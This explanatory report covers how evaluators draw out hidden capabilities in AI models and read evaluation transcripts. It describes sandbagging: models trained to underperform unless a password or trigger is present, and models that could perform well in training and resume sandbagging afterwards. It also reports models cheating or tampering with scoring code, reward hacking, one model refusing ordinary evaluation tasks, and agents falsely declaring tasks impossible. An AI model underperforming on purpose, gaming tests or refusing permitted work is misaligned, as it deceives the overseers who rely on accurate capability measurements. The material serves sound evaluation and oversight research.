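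Researchers can test a probe properly only if they know which capabilities are hidden in a model. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore built password-locked models by training strong models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. A locked model's score with the password shows how much performance a probe should recover. Most of the locked models had about 7 billion parameters, and the tasks were programming, mathematics, finding bugs in code, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

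On the tasks with long answers, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred, perhaps because a single-letter answer carries little information. Training on one locked subject usually unlocked the others, even when each had its own password. But training on a subject that had never been locked did little to unlock the locked ones, so the control with unrelated examples can miss a hidden skill.

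The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Locked models trained on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, ended up better than Llama 7B but often scored far below their level with the password, no matter how many answers they trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude model. In fault-finding, even training on the reference answers left the model far below its score with the password, probably because it could not imitate them well.

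The experiments also included reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and needs no demonstrations. In one version, the model attempted 640 problems per round and trained on its best 64 answers. All 64 can be correct if the model gets 20% of the problems right, but at 1% only about six are correct and the other 58 are failures picked at random. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and fault-finding when the locked model was good enough initially, but did worse in mathematics, where the model rarely found a correct answer.

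These locks may be unusually easy to undo. In a small-scale test, models trained with the lock from the start took two to four times as much data to unlock as models given it afterwards. Training on the weak model's own answers slightly raised scores on two of the four tasks, which suggests that some of the recovery came from disturbing the lock rather than from the content of the demonstrations.

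*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning with prompting and with steering, which alters a model's internal activity as it runs. The test models included locked versions of Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and "circuit-broken" models with an added defence that disrupts their internal activity. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) summarises the results: prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden skills but steering failed, and only fine-tuning worked for writing code. *The Elicitation Game* recommended fine-tuning.

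Le and colleagues dispute the verdict on steering, but they still regard fine-tuning as the most reliable method that changes the model's weights. They compared it with other methods on eleven locked models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. In one of the smallest, accuracy stayed low until a single internal quantity passed a threshold, then jumped. That may help explain why so few examples can undo a password lock. A model that underperforms for more complicated reasons might have no such threshold.

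### The auditing games

In practice, an evaluator doesn't know whether a model is hiding anything. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, recreated this uncertainty with two teams in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. The red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and the blue team had to identify the sandbagging models.

One sandbagger, Cedar, was a version of Llama 3.3 70B that imitated the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on many tasks unless the prompt contained a password. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking tasks, and only when the descriptions of its tools had the usual indentation. The red team gave two of the three honest models odd habits, such as switching languages, to make them look suspicious.

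The blue team first spent 160 person-hours on the models without being able to train them. It classified one of the five models correctly and concluded that only Cedar was fit to deploy. It then had another 80 person-hours in which it could train them. For each test it tried, the team trained the model repeatedly on a Claude model's solution to one task. Cedar's scores rose sharply, and the team raised its estimate of the chance that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. It still classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because it ran out of time. It never trained Oak on a hacking task. Later analysis showed that doing so would have raised Oak's score by 35 points.

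Honest models sometimes improved as well. The table compares what each lock was hiding with the gain from a single demonstration.

| Model | Test | Hidden by the lock | Gain after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak (sandbagger) | Hacking | 13 points | 35 points |
| Baobab (honest) | Graduate-level science | No lock | 10 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B (honest, for reference) | General reasoning | No lock | 10 points |

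Training raised Oak's score nearly three times as much as supplying its password did, and Cedar also scored higher after training than with its password. The demonstration may have taught both models something, or drawn out ability that the password had not. An evaluator who attributed the whole gain to sandbagging would have greatly overestimated how much ability Oak's password lock was hiding.

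Noughts and crosses was the clearest case of teaching. The computer opponent always played the same way, so a model could win every game by repeating the moves in its one demonstration. Most models reached almost 100%. Using few examples therefore doesn't prevent teaching if the test items are nearly identical.

The blue team also chose the checkpoint with the largest gain on the evaluation itself, rather than on a separate tuning set. With 100 questions, accuracy near 50% and ten checkpoints whose results correlate at 0.8, this choice would add about 3 percentage points to the measured gain even if training had no effect.

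Training on unrelated examples raised the scores of one sandbagger, Cedar, but not those of the other, Oak. After training on a science question, Cedar gained 17 points on hacking and 41 on noughts and crosses. Oak's hacking score did not improve after training on reasoning or programming. The honest reference model gained 10 points on reasoning from a programming example, as much as it gained from a reasoning example. Training meant to reduce refusals did not raise either sandbagger's scores, although earlier studies had reported some success with it.

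Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it, and they recommend that developers train models on examples of the task being tested. This makes sense for finding out how dangerous a model could be, since a gain is worth knowing about even if the model was honest. It is less useful for finding out whether the model had been sandbagging. The evidence is also narrow, because both sandbagging models came from the same original model and were trained directly to underperform. A model that learned on its own when to sandbag might also resist the training.

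### When nobody can write a good demonstration

All these probes need a person or a stronger model to supply correct answers. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* tested supervisors weaker than the model they were examining, using tasks in competition mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming. According to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations*, the sandbagging model was a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that gave plausible wrong answers up to 90% of the time when instructed to. The supervisors were GPT-4o mini and the even weaker Llama 3.1 8B.

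Fine-tuning on demonstrations from a moderately weaker supervisor recovered nearly all of the model's performance. When the supervisor was much weaker, fine-tuning was not enough, but adding reinforcement learning afterwards recovered the rest. Reinforcement learning alone almost always led to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high grade without doing the task well. Training on the demonstrations first apparently stopped the model from sandbagging, so that there were good answers to reward.

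The combined method failed when the model could tell training from deployment, because it could perform well in training and go back to sandbagging afterwards. An evaluator should therefore keep the scores from the training runs. If the model scored much higher in training than on similar tasks afterwards, it may have the skill despite its low score on the final test.

### A developer's full-effort probe

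OpenAI ran a much larger probe before it released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that anyone can download and retrain. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's best reinforcement learning methods to make the model as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

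For biology, they combined specialist data with training in web research. They also wrote extra tasks on finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, because early experiments showed that the model was furthest behind human experts at this. The trained model improved substantially on many tests, partly because it no longer refused to answer. It beat OpenAI's o3 by one point on one of the company's own tests and scored lower on the rest. It was still worse than the experts at finding mistakes in protocols.

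For hacking, the model trained on 264 competition challenges. Wallace and colleagues used a second set to decide when to stop training and held back the professional-level challenges for the final test. The model's score on those rose slightly, but within the margin of error. Neither the model nor o3 solved any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Supervised fine-tuning and two ways of using extra attempts each added no more than 4 points.

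OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach "High" capability even after this training. "High" is OpenAI's threshold for capabilities that significantly increase the risk of severe harm. The results contributed to the decision to release the model.

The probe supports this conclusion better for biology than for hacking. Most of the hacking failures came from general problems, such as misjudging time limits, misusing tools and giving up on promising approaches. A better scaffold might have fixed some of them. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that theirs was simple and that more elaborate ones had helped in other studies. They also say they may have fallen short of the model's maximum partly because their training sets were small and had no examples of previously unknown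 flaws in real software.

OpenAI did not give rival open-weight models the same fine-tuning as gpt-oss, so the rivals' worst-case scores are probably too low. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was, which is the safer error when deciding whether to release a model.

### What a protocol can specify

A protocol can specify the number of examples, the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the model's weights), the learning rate and the number of training steps. It can require held-out tasks and a rule for choosing the final version. It can also name the control models and require the same training for each. Two teams with the same data and instructions should then get similar results.

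Choosing the data is harder to standardise. The best available answers may not suit a particular model. Taylor and colleagues warn that training a reasoning model on another model's solutions could disrupt its own way of reasoning. To avoid this, Wallace and colleagues had gpt-oss rewrite a stronger model's solutions in its own words, but gpt-oss's score did not improve. The extra biology tasks also required someone to notice a weakness in the early results and know how to write exercises for it.

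A failed training run can look just like a missing capability. Greenblatt and colleagues had difficulty getting PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to work. A team that had tried only PPO and not realised the training was at fault could have reported that the model lacked the skill. Training can also damage a model. A protocol can require checks that the training error is falling and that scores on an unrelated benchmark have not dropped, but somebody has to work out why a check failed and what to change.

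The best safeguard is probably a positive control, a model known to have a hidden skill. If a probe can't unlock a password-locked model of similar size on a similar task, its failure on the model being evaluated is little evidence that the skill is absent. The blue team did something like this when it tried single-example training on models from a practice game, where it already knew the answers. A protocol can easily require such a test, but passing it shows only that the probe can undo that kind of lock. The evaluator still has to judge whether the probe was strong enough for the model in question.

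### Who can run a probe

A prompt needs only an ordinary connection to a model, but a probe needs permission to change it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort access into three levels:

| Access | What an evaluator can do |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Send prompts and read outputs, sometimes from a version without safety training |
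| Grey-box | Fine-tune the model on her own data and see the probabilities of output tokens |
| White-box | Examine and change the model's internal activity, and fine-tune with her own loss function, the formula that training tries to minimise |

Supervised fine-tuning requires at least grey-box access, and some forms of reinforcement learning may require white-box access. Charnock and colleagues report that developers often limit outside evaluators to black-box access, which rules out fine-tuning on even a single example. For most closed models, only the developer can run a fine-tuning probe, and developers have a commercial interest in low scores on dangerous capabilities. Anyone can run a probe on an open-weight model, but few outside groups could match the budget that Wallace and colleagues assumed.

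Developers have security reasons for restricting access. A leaked training set could help someone misuse the model, and token probabilities can reveal details of its design. Granting access also takes staff time.

Time is another constraint. The AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The blue team could not train every model on every test in its 80 person-hours, equivalent to half a working week for four people, even though it had the weights and had prepared its methods in advance.

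Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers could let outsiders work through a controlled interface while keeping the weights on their own servers. An evaluator could submit training data and test the resulting model. She would also need the training logs, and probably help from the developer's engineers, to tell whether a low score came from the model or from a failed training run.

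## Reading transcripts and deciding why a run failed

A failed run lowers the score by the same amount whether the model lacked the skill, refused to start or never received the full instructions. An evaluator can often tell which happened by reading the transcript. She then has to decide whether to fix the cause and whether the failure should count against the model.

### METR's procedure

METR's elicitation guidelines of 2024 turn this reading into a procedure. The evaluators give the model good tools and some basic training in using them, run it on the tuning set and sort the failures into three types:

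| Type of failure | Examples | During tuning | In the final evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious: easy to fix, with a fix that would help on almost any task | The scaffold truncates the instructions; the model refuses on ethical grounds | Fix every one | Fix and rerun, patch and continue, or count as a success |
| Real limitation: no obvious fix | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Make an honest attempt to fix it | Leave as a failure |
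| Tradeoff: easy to fix here, but the fix could do harm on other tasks | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Fix the most important, or decide to treat them as spurious | Leave as a failure, unless the team decided to treat them as spurious |

The team repeats the cycle until no spurious failures remain and it has dealt with every major type of failure. It may also stop once it has dealt with the five most important types and new ones keep appearing. It runs the evaluation set only after it stops.

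METR suggests some tests for whether a model's fault is spurious or a real limitation. An attentive person with no knowledge of the subject should be able to spot and correct a spurious fault, and the fault should recur in the same direction. Always underestimating how many tokens a plan will need is spurious, for example, but guessing too high and too low at random is a real limitation. A gap in knowledge is spurious if one general fact, such as today's date, would fix it on every task, but it is a real limitation if each task needs its own hint.

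A third party can review the work from the transcripts of the final runs. The reviewer checks that each failed run has a summary of what went wrong, and that the rules allow that kind of failure to stand, such as a real limitation that the team tried and failed to fix during tuning. The reviewer also looks for signs of gaming. A developer that wanted a low score could get one by choosing which runs to exclude or rerun, so METR treats a significant drop in the score from these decisions as evidence of gaming. METR is also stricter about treating a success as spurious than a failure. If the model passed a task, evaluators may alter and rerun it only if the code clearly departs from the task's specification, or if a person who repeats the task finds it significantly easier than before.

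METR called all this "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". It had not yet run a full evaluation with this method, and no experiment had confirmed that the three types were natural groups. The term "spurious failure" has nevertheless caught on among evaluators, and METR's own methods have become more elaborate. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026), a guide co-written by a METR researcher, reports that METR combined three ways of detecting problems when it evaluated GPT-5.

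### Forty runs

Suppose the evaluator gives an agent 40 tasks, with one run each, and 20 runs fail. She reads the failures and finds that 8 are spurious, 7 are real limitations and 5 are tradeoffs. Her score depends on which of them she forgives:

| Rule | Successes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Score the runs as they happened | 20 of 40 | 50% |
| Count spurious failures as successes | 28 of 40 | 70% |
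| Count spurious failures and tradeoffs as successes | 33 of 40 | 82.5% |

Counting a failure as a success assumes that the model would have finished the task if nothing had gone wrong, which is often too generous. The model succeeded in 20 of the 32 runs without a spurious failure, or 62.5%. If the eight repaired runs succeed at the same rate, five will pass and the score will be 62.5% instead of 70%. If she repairs the tradeoffs too, the same reasoning gives about 74% instead of 82.5%. Even these figures may be high, because a bug gets more chances to interfere when a task is long and difficult.

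An evaluator should rerun the repaired tasks if she has the resources, because that measures the result instead of assuming it. If she doesn't, counting spurious failures as successes is the cautious choice for a safety test, provided she also reports the score from the original run.

### One run, three labels

In one of the tradeoff runs, the agent had to find the account an intruder had used. It wrote a program to read the log, and the program crashed on an unusual date format. The agent tried once to fix the crash, then submitted the most common account name with 85% of its tokens unused.

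Three readers could follow the guidelines and classify this failure differently. One could call it spurious, because METR's list of spurious failures includes giving up with plenty of budget left, and a reminder about the budget might fix it. Another could call it a tradeoff, which is how METR classes abandoning an approach too easily, because a model that learns to persist may waste its budget on hopeless approaches elsewhere. A third, who knows about logs, might decide that the agent didn't understand the date format and call the failure a real limitation, because it came from a lack of technical knowledge.

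Even an apparent bug can be hard to classify. For example, when the agent's browser fails to show part of a web page, METR advises treating the failure as underperformance by the agent if the fix would be special code for that one page, because such a fix can easily overfit to the test.

An experiment can settle some of these disputes. The evaluator can add the budget reminder and rerun the task several times. If the agent now usually succeeds, she has good evidence that it failed for lack of the reminder. If it still fails, it may lack the knowledge or need a better reminder, and she again has to judge which.

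In the example, changing one label moves the score by 2.5 points. If two readers agree on 16 of the 20 failures, their scores could still differ by up to 10 points.

### When a success may not count

Evaluators also need to read the transcripts of successful runs, because a model can pass a test by finding the answers online or tampering with the scoring code. How they score such runs can matter more than anything else in the evaluation, as METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol show.

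METR summarises a model's ability by its time horizon at a 50% success rate, and measures the length of each task by how long a skilled person would take. To estimate it, METR gives the model tasks of many lengths and fits a curve of the form

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β* (log *h* − log *t*),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *p* is the model's chance of success, *β* sets how steeply success falls with length, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the right-hand side is zero and *p* is 50%.

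In June 2026, METR put Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. METR does not regard any of these figures as robust.

An invented example helps explain why the estimate is so sensitive. A model passes 80% of one-hour tasks and 60% of eight-hour tasks, but it cheated in a third of its eight-hour successes. If those successes count, a curve through the two points reaches 50% at about 19 hours. If they count as failures, the success rate on eight-hour tasks drops to 40% and the curve reaches 50% at 5 hours. Relabelling a fifth of the eight-hour runs therefore changes the time horizon almost fourfold.

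When a model succeeds through an unforeseen shortcut, the right way to score the run depends on the claim being tested. Some people count the run as a success because finding the shortcut is a capability. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) reply in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that a benchmark is supposed to predict how a model will behave elsewhere, and a success that depends on a loophole may not survive a small change in the setting. Both sides have a point. An official who asks whether Sol can do a week of honest engineering should count cheating as failure, but if she is worried about models that evade controls, the cheating is part of the evidence. A protocol can fix the scoring rule in advance or require a score under every rule.

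Checking transcripts for cheating also requires a definition of cheating. NIST's instructions for a hacking test forbade models to look up "any additional information" about a software flaw, but its staff considered it reasonable for a model to download the program's source code, as a human researcher would. They rewrote the rule to allow the source code and forbid published analyses of the flaw. After this and similar changes, their automatic reviewer raised fewer false alarms.

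### What AISI found in 6,390 transcripts

UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (2025) illustrates what evaluators can miss if they look only at scores. The institute ran nine models on 71 hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each. Its staff read some of the failed runs from ten tasks, then used programs and a language model to check how common the problems they found were.

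One of the nine models, which AISI anonymised as B4, refused to do the work in about 30% of its attempts. These transcripts were about 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in them were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually entered the refusal through the tool for submitting answers, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The scoring software recorded each of these attempts as an ordinary failure.

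Other models stopped working after an initial attempt, without refusing outright. They declared the task impossible, asked an absent user for help, or summarised their progress and made no more tool calls. AISI's staff also noticed that two models from one developer hardly used their reasoning mode, although reasoning effort was set to high.

AISI did not rerun the affected tasks, so nobody knows how much the refusals lowered B4's score. If they were spread evenly across tasks, B4 still made about seven genuine attempts at each. For a task it could solve one time in five, its chance of at least one success would drop only from 89% to 79%. If B4 refused some tasks every time, its results on those tasks don't measure its capability. There is some evidence that it did. In a sample of ten failed attempts, each at a task that no model ever solved, B4 hardly used its programming tools in seven.

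UK AISI criticised its own transcript reading as too loose and called for a tighter protocol, with standard notes and a sampling procedure that sets a statistical limit on how common a problem could be. The rule of three gives the simplest such limit. If an evaluator reads *n* randomly chosen transcripts and finds no case of a problem, she can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than about 3/*n* of all the transcripts. At that confidence level, she needs about 60 clean transcripts to rule out a problem that affects more than 5% of them, and about 300 to rule out one that affects more than 1%.

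She should also sample each model separately. B4's refusals made up only about 3% of all 6,390 transcripts, so a reader who picked 60 at random would have had a 13% chance of seeing none of them. Reading ten transcripts from each model, 90 in all, would have reduced that chance to 3%.

### Scanners

No team can read every transcript of a large evaluation, so evaluators increasingly use scanners, programs that search transcripts for a pattern. Some look for particular words, and others put a question to a language model. In a guide, Dubois and colleagues, from AISI, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), METR and several other organisations, set out a standard way to build a scanner. The evaluator decides what to find out, organises the transcripts, explores them, narrows the question to detectable signals, builds the scanner, checks it against human labels and uses the results.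 CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* adds that several of the guide's practices came from the center's own research on cheating.

For exploratory reading, the guide recommends sampling both passes and failures of different lengths, including tasks on which repeated attempts gave different results. Runs that ended close to a limit may point to a fault in the tools, and a success after suspiciously few steps may mean the model found a shortcut. The guide also suggests reading the failures of a model that solved hard tasks but missed easy ones.

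Dubois and colleagues illustrate the method with a scanner for refusals in a hacking test. They first searched for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", but this missed refusals that were phrased differently. They then wrote definitions of an earnest attempt and of partial, indirect and persistent refusals for a language model to apply. The scanner's labels matched a researcher's on 99.0% of 400 transcripts. The guide names GPT-5 as the scanner in one sentence but credits the result to Claude Sonnet 4 in the next, so it is unclear which model produced it.

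While checking the results, the researchers noticed that some agents gave up and claimed the task was unsolvable, so they widened their definition of an indirect refusal to include these agents. The new definition may be right, but it would also label a real limitation as a refusal if an agent gave up because the task was beyond it. The 99% measures how well the scanner applied the old definition and is not evidence that either definition correctly separates refusals from real limitations.

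Researchers usually check a scanner by calculating its precision, the share of flagged transcripts that people agree it should have flagged, and its recall, the share of true cases that it found. To measure recall, people also have to read transcripts that the scanner did not flag and look for cases it missed. The guide recommends that the readers not see the scanner's answers or know what result the researchers expect. Several people should label each transcript if the question is subjective.

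Whether precision or recall matters more in a scanner depends on its purpose. NIST found it useful to begin with scanners that flagged too much, such as any use of internet search, because people could discard the false alarms later. It also ran several language models as reviewers and used their disagreements to find unclear rules. People confirmed every case of successful cheating that NIST reported.

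*Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) applies the guide to a different question, whether a model's final answer agrees with its reasoning. It uses one scanner for all the models under test, so differences between scanners cannot affect the comparison. A bias in that scanner still can, and Dubois and colleagues note that models sometimes favour their own outputs or those of similar models.

Scanning has a modest cost. AISI paid about £30 to check 90 long transcripts for one statement, message by message. At that rate, checking all 6,390 transcripts would cost about £2,100 per statement. AISI had first given the scanner whole transcripts, but this was less reliable.

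### How often readers agree

The best published figures on agreement come from Kirgis and colleagues. They examined 50 tasks in the airline part of τ-bench, the test of customer-service agents, and judged whether the failures on each task were the agent's fault or the test's. A team at Amazon had examined the same tasks, but Kirgis and colleagues learned of this only after finishing their own analysis. Kirgis and colleagues also gave two language models the transcripts and a written procedure. The models had to check whether the agent had followed the airline's policy and the customer's instructions. They could blame the test only if the agent had followed both and the answer key conflicted with the policy, the database or a reasonable reading of the request.

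Two readers who guess at random will agree on many tasks by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *a* is the observed agreement and *c* is the agreement expected by chance, then

*κ* = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*),

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The values below follow from the published counts.

| Readers | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Kirgis's team and Amazon's team | 82% | 0.64 |
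| Kirgis's team and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 0.60 |
| Kirgis's team and GPT-5 | 72% | 0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 | 80% | 0.54 |

Sonnet agreed with Kirgis's team almost as often as the other human team did. The comparison slightly favours the models, because Kirgis's team started its manual checks from automatic labels. It also covers only fifty tasks, so each percentage has a margin of error of 10 points or more.

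The models' errors were unevenly split between false alarms and misses. Kirgis's team found faults in 25 tasks. Sonnet flagged 24 of these but also 9 of the 25 sound ones, which gives it a recall of 96% and a precision of 73%. On a better-made test where only 10% of tasks had faults, Sonnet would flag 42% of all tasks if its error rates stayed the same, and fewer than a quarter of the flagged tasks would be faulty. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a scanner's precision on one benchmark will hold on another, and they have to repeat the human check.

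Removing the 25 faulty tasks roughly doubled the agents' average score, from 20.8% to 40.0%. The score is the share of tasks an agent passes in all five attempts. Some of the increase could be an artefact of the search, which began with tasks agents almost never passed. Removing such tasks would raise the average even if they had no faults. But the researchers checked every task by hand, and Amazon's team had independently flagged 20 of the same 25, so most of the correction is probably sound.

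Critics object that a scanner is also an AI system that needs evaluating, and that evaluating each evaluator could go on forever. Kirgis and colleagues answer that finding one specific behaviour in a transcript is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps, so a model that is a poor agent can still read transcripts competently. That is a good answer for behaviours as plain as a refusal. But judgments about who was at fault are ultimately checked against human labels, and two careful human teams disagreed about 9 of 50 tasks. A scanner that matched one team perfectly would still disagree with the other on those nine.

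### Comparing transcripts to predict capability

Some researchers hope to use transcripts for more than explaining failures. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) tests whether the way a model solves easy problems can predict how well it will do on harder ones. For each half-year, the researchers used models whose ability they had already measured as references for the next half-year's models. They kept only transcripts of easy problems that the models had solved, so correctness could not distinguish the models. A language model then compared the transcripts in pairs.

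The predictions from these comparisons had a mean squared error of 0.26 on the study's ability scale, or a typical error of about half a unit. A baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the references had a mean squared error of 1.37, about five times as large. This baseline is easy to beat because new models tend to be better than old ones, and one that allowed for recent progress would have been a harder test. Still, the other ways of using the transcripts did much worse against it. When a language model scored transcripts one at a time, the mean squared error was 1.01, not significantly better than the baseline.

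The comparisons clearly beat the baseline in programming and hacking, but the improvements in science and mathematics could have been due to chance. Hiding the models' private reasoning raised the error in programming from 0.18 to 0.62. That is a handicap for outside evaluators, who often can't see a closed model's reasoning, although the comparisons still beat the baseline for all six closed models in the study.

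The method failed badly on the first reasoning models of early 2025. Using references from late 2024, it underestimated their mathematical ability by 2 to 3 units. Hiding the reasoning reduced the error, but not by a statistically significant amount, so the transcripts' unfamiliar look was probably not the whole explanation.

An evaluator could use such a prediction to check her elicitation. If a model's work on easy tasks resembles that of much stronger models but its score on hard tasks is low, something in the scaffold may be holding it back. The study did not test this use, and its predictions failed for reasoning models. That is a reason for caution, because the check would be most useful for new kinds of models.

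### How far reading can be codified

Much of this work can follow written rules. A protocol can define the types of failure with examples, set the number of transcripts to read per model, and require two people to label each failed run separately before comparing their labels. It can also require them to publish their kappa and, where they could not agree, to give the score under each reader's labels. In the example of 40 runs, they might report 65% to 75% instead of 70%. An outsider with the transcripts and the labels could check all of it.

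Written rules help less with a failure that nobody has described yet. The AISI staff who found B4's refusals had no category for a model that apologises through the answer tool, but they noticed it when they read some failed runs. Dubois and colleagues built their refusal scanner only after an unexpectedly low score led them to read the transcripts.

Teams can make some of this noticing routine. A plot of transcript lengths also revealed B4's refusals, as a cluster of runs about 800 messages long, and any team can draw that plot for every model. NIST had its reviewers compare each success with the intended solution and flag any difference, which can catch a shortcut nobody has thought of. An evaluator can also ask a language model to find where a failed run departed from a known solution. Dubois and colleagues also recommend giving scanners an "other" category, with an explanation for each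 entry, so that odd cases reach a person.

These methods work when the failure looks odd. But a failure can also look like ordinary weakness, as Sol's did when the ARC-AGI-3 harness discarded its reasoning after every move. The researchers who found that fault had seen the model run properly and knew what was missing. UK AISI has released a tool, Transect, that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript, but they still have to come up with the interpretation themselves.

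A team can at least measure how well its readers find faults that the protocol does not list. A colleague could plant some, such as a tool that silently drops every tenth line of its output, and count how many the readers find.

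## Deciding that enough elicitation has been done

An evaluator who has fixed every fault she can find in the transcripts may still have a low score. She then has to decide whether to keep searching or to report that the model is weak. The decision is hard for the following reason:

1. A low score shows that a model is weak only if the elicitation was competent.
2. The usual sign of competent elicitation is that it finds the capability.
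3. A low score means that the elicitation did not find it.

A low score therefore lacks the usual evidence that it can be trusted, so the evaluator needs other evidence of her competence.

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that a model can break into a certain kind of network. If her method would reveal that ability nine times out of ten and the model fails the test, the probability drops to 4%. If her method would reveal it only one time in ten, the same result lowers the probability only to 28%.

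Running more trials does not show that the elicitation was good enough. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat absence as something to test statistically. The evaluator picks a worrying success rate and checks whether her results rule it out. By the rule of three, 300 failures in 300 trials would rule out a rate above 1%. But this is the rate for one model with one elicitation method. If the scaffold cut off the instructions, even a capable model would fail all 300 trials. In Asterisk magazine's *Intelligence Testing*, an evaluator answered "Not very" when asked how confident one could be that a capability was absent after a long search had failed to find it.

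### The experimenter's regress

Physicists had a similar problem in the early 1970s. Joseph Weber claimed that oscillations he measured in a large metal bar came from gravitational waves, the faint disturbances that accelerating masses produce. Six other experiments found nothing. Either Weber was wrong or the other groups had built poor detectors.

In *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, Collins (2018) explains why physicists could not settle their disagreement about gravitational waves by repeating the experiment. Detecting the waves takes skill and tacit knowledge, so the only reliable way to tell whether someone has done the experiment properly is to look at the result. But the physicists disagreed about what the right result was. Collins calls this problem the experimenter's regress.

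The regress does not arise in every experiment. Collins's laser builders also struggled to get their equipment working, but they always knew when they had succeeded. Franklin and Collins recall in *Two Kinds of Case Study and a New Agreement* (2016) that a working laser could vaporise concrete.

*Son of Seven Sexes* (Collins, 1981) describes the dispute over Joseph Weber's claim to have detected gravitational waves. A physicist who looked for the waves and found nothing could conclude either that there were none to detect or that he lacked the skill to detect them. The dispute ended with a change in what physicists were willing to say, as Richard Garwin published an unambiguous rejection of Weber's claim and others followed.

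Allan Franklin, a philosopher and historian of physics, thinks the evidence played a larger part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), an entry he co-wrote, describes how Weber's critics checked their results by exchanging data and analysis programs. They ran Weber's preferred analysis on their own data and still found no gravitational waves. They also injected pulses of known energy into their detectors and picked them up, which Weber could not do with his. Weber had meanwhile admitted that a programming error had created false matches between his two detectors. Franklin concludes that physicists made a reasoned judgement, although they had no formal rule for how many errors should discredit a result.

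Collins was not persuaded that the pulses settled anything. *Changing Order* (Collins 1985) objects that Weber could have denied that an artificial pulse resembles a gravitational wave. Collins does not think the critics behaved irrationally, though, and by 2016 he and Franklin agreed that acceptance of a scientific result has a social component. They still disagreed about historical method and about what some of the physicists had intended.

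### How far the comparison holds

No published work seems to apply Collins's argument to elicitation, so the comparison is an inference from his case. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, come close when they argue that treating a score as evidence of capability assumes a theory of what capability is. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) describes a related regress, in which an evaluator can certify only the differences it can detect, and anyone who checks the evaluator has limits too.

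The biggest difference from the gravitational-wave case is that successful elicitation is usually easy to recognise. Physicists disputed Weber's positive result as much as the negative ones. If a model breaks into a test network and returns the hidden password, and the transcript shows that it didn't cheat, nobody has to trust the evaluator's skill. The password makes success as plain as the vaporised concrete did. The regress therefore applies mainly to low scores, and it ends as soon as one team gets a high one. Any later team that gets a low score from the same model on the same tasks knows that something is wrong with its method. According to Collins, physicists reached a similar point after the 2015 detection, when they could judge an experiment's competence by its outcome.

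An evaluator is also supposed to try every setting, and she can do so honestly because she has a separate evaluation set for the final score. The same practice helped to discredit Weber. One of his critics described him turning every knob until he got a signal and then trying many thresholds on the same data, though Collins notes that this was a widely held view and not an eyewitness account.

Franklin's checks have close counterparts for low scores. In its guidelines, METR advises evaluators to run their whole procedure on a reference model, such as GPT-4 at the time, and confirm that the score is reasonable. Collins's objection also applies, since the reference model may not resemble the new one. For example, a reference model that never relied on keeping its earlier reasoning would not have exposed the fault in the ARC-AGI-3 harness that lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score. The checks therefore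 give good reason to trust a low score when the model is much like its predecessors, but much less reason when it works in a new way.

### What each stopping rule leaves open

The simplest rule is to stop when the budget runs out. METR designed its 2024 protocol so that a small team could complete it in around a month with a few million dollars. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes a pilot with three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days, manual work and elicitation tailored to the model take one to two weeks, and the most intensive tests take several weeks. Concerning or surprising results in one tier trigger the next.

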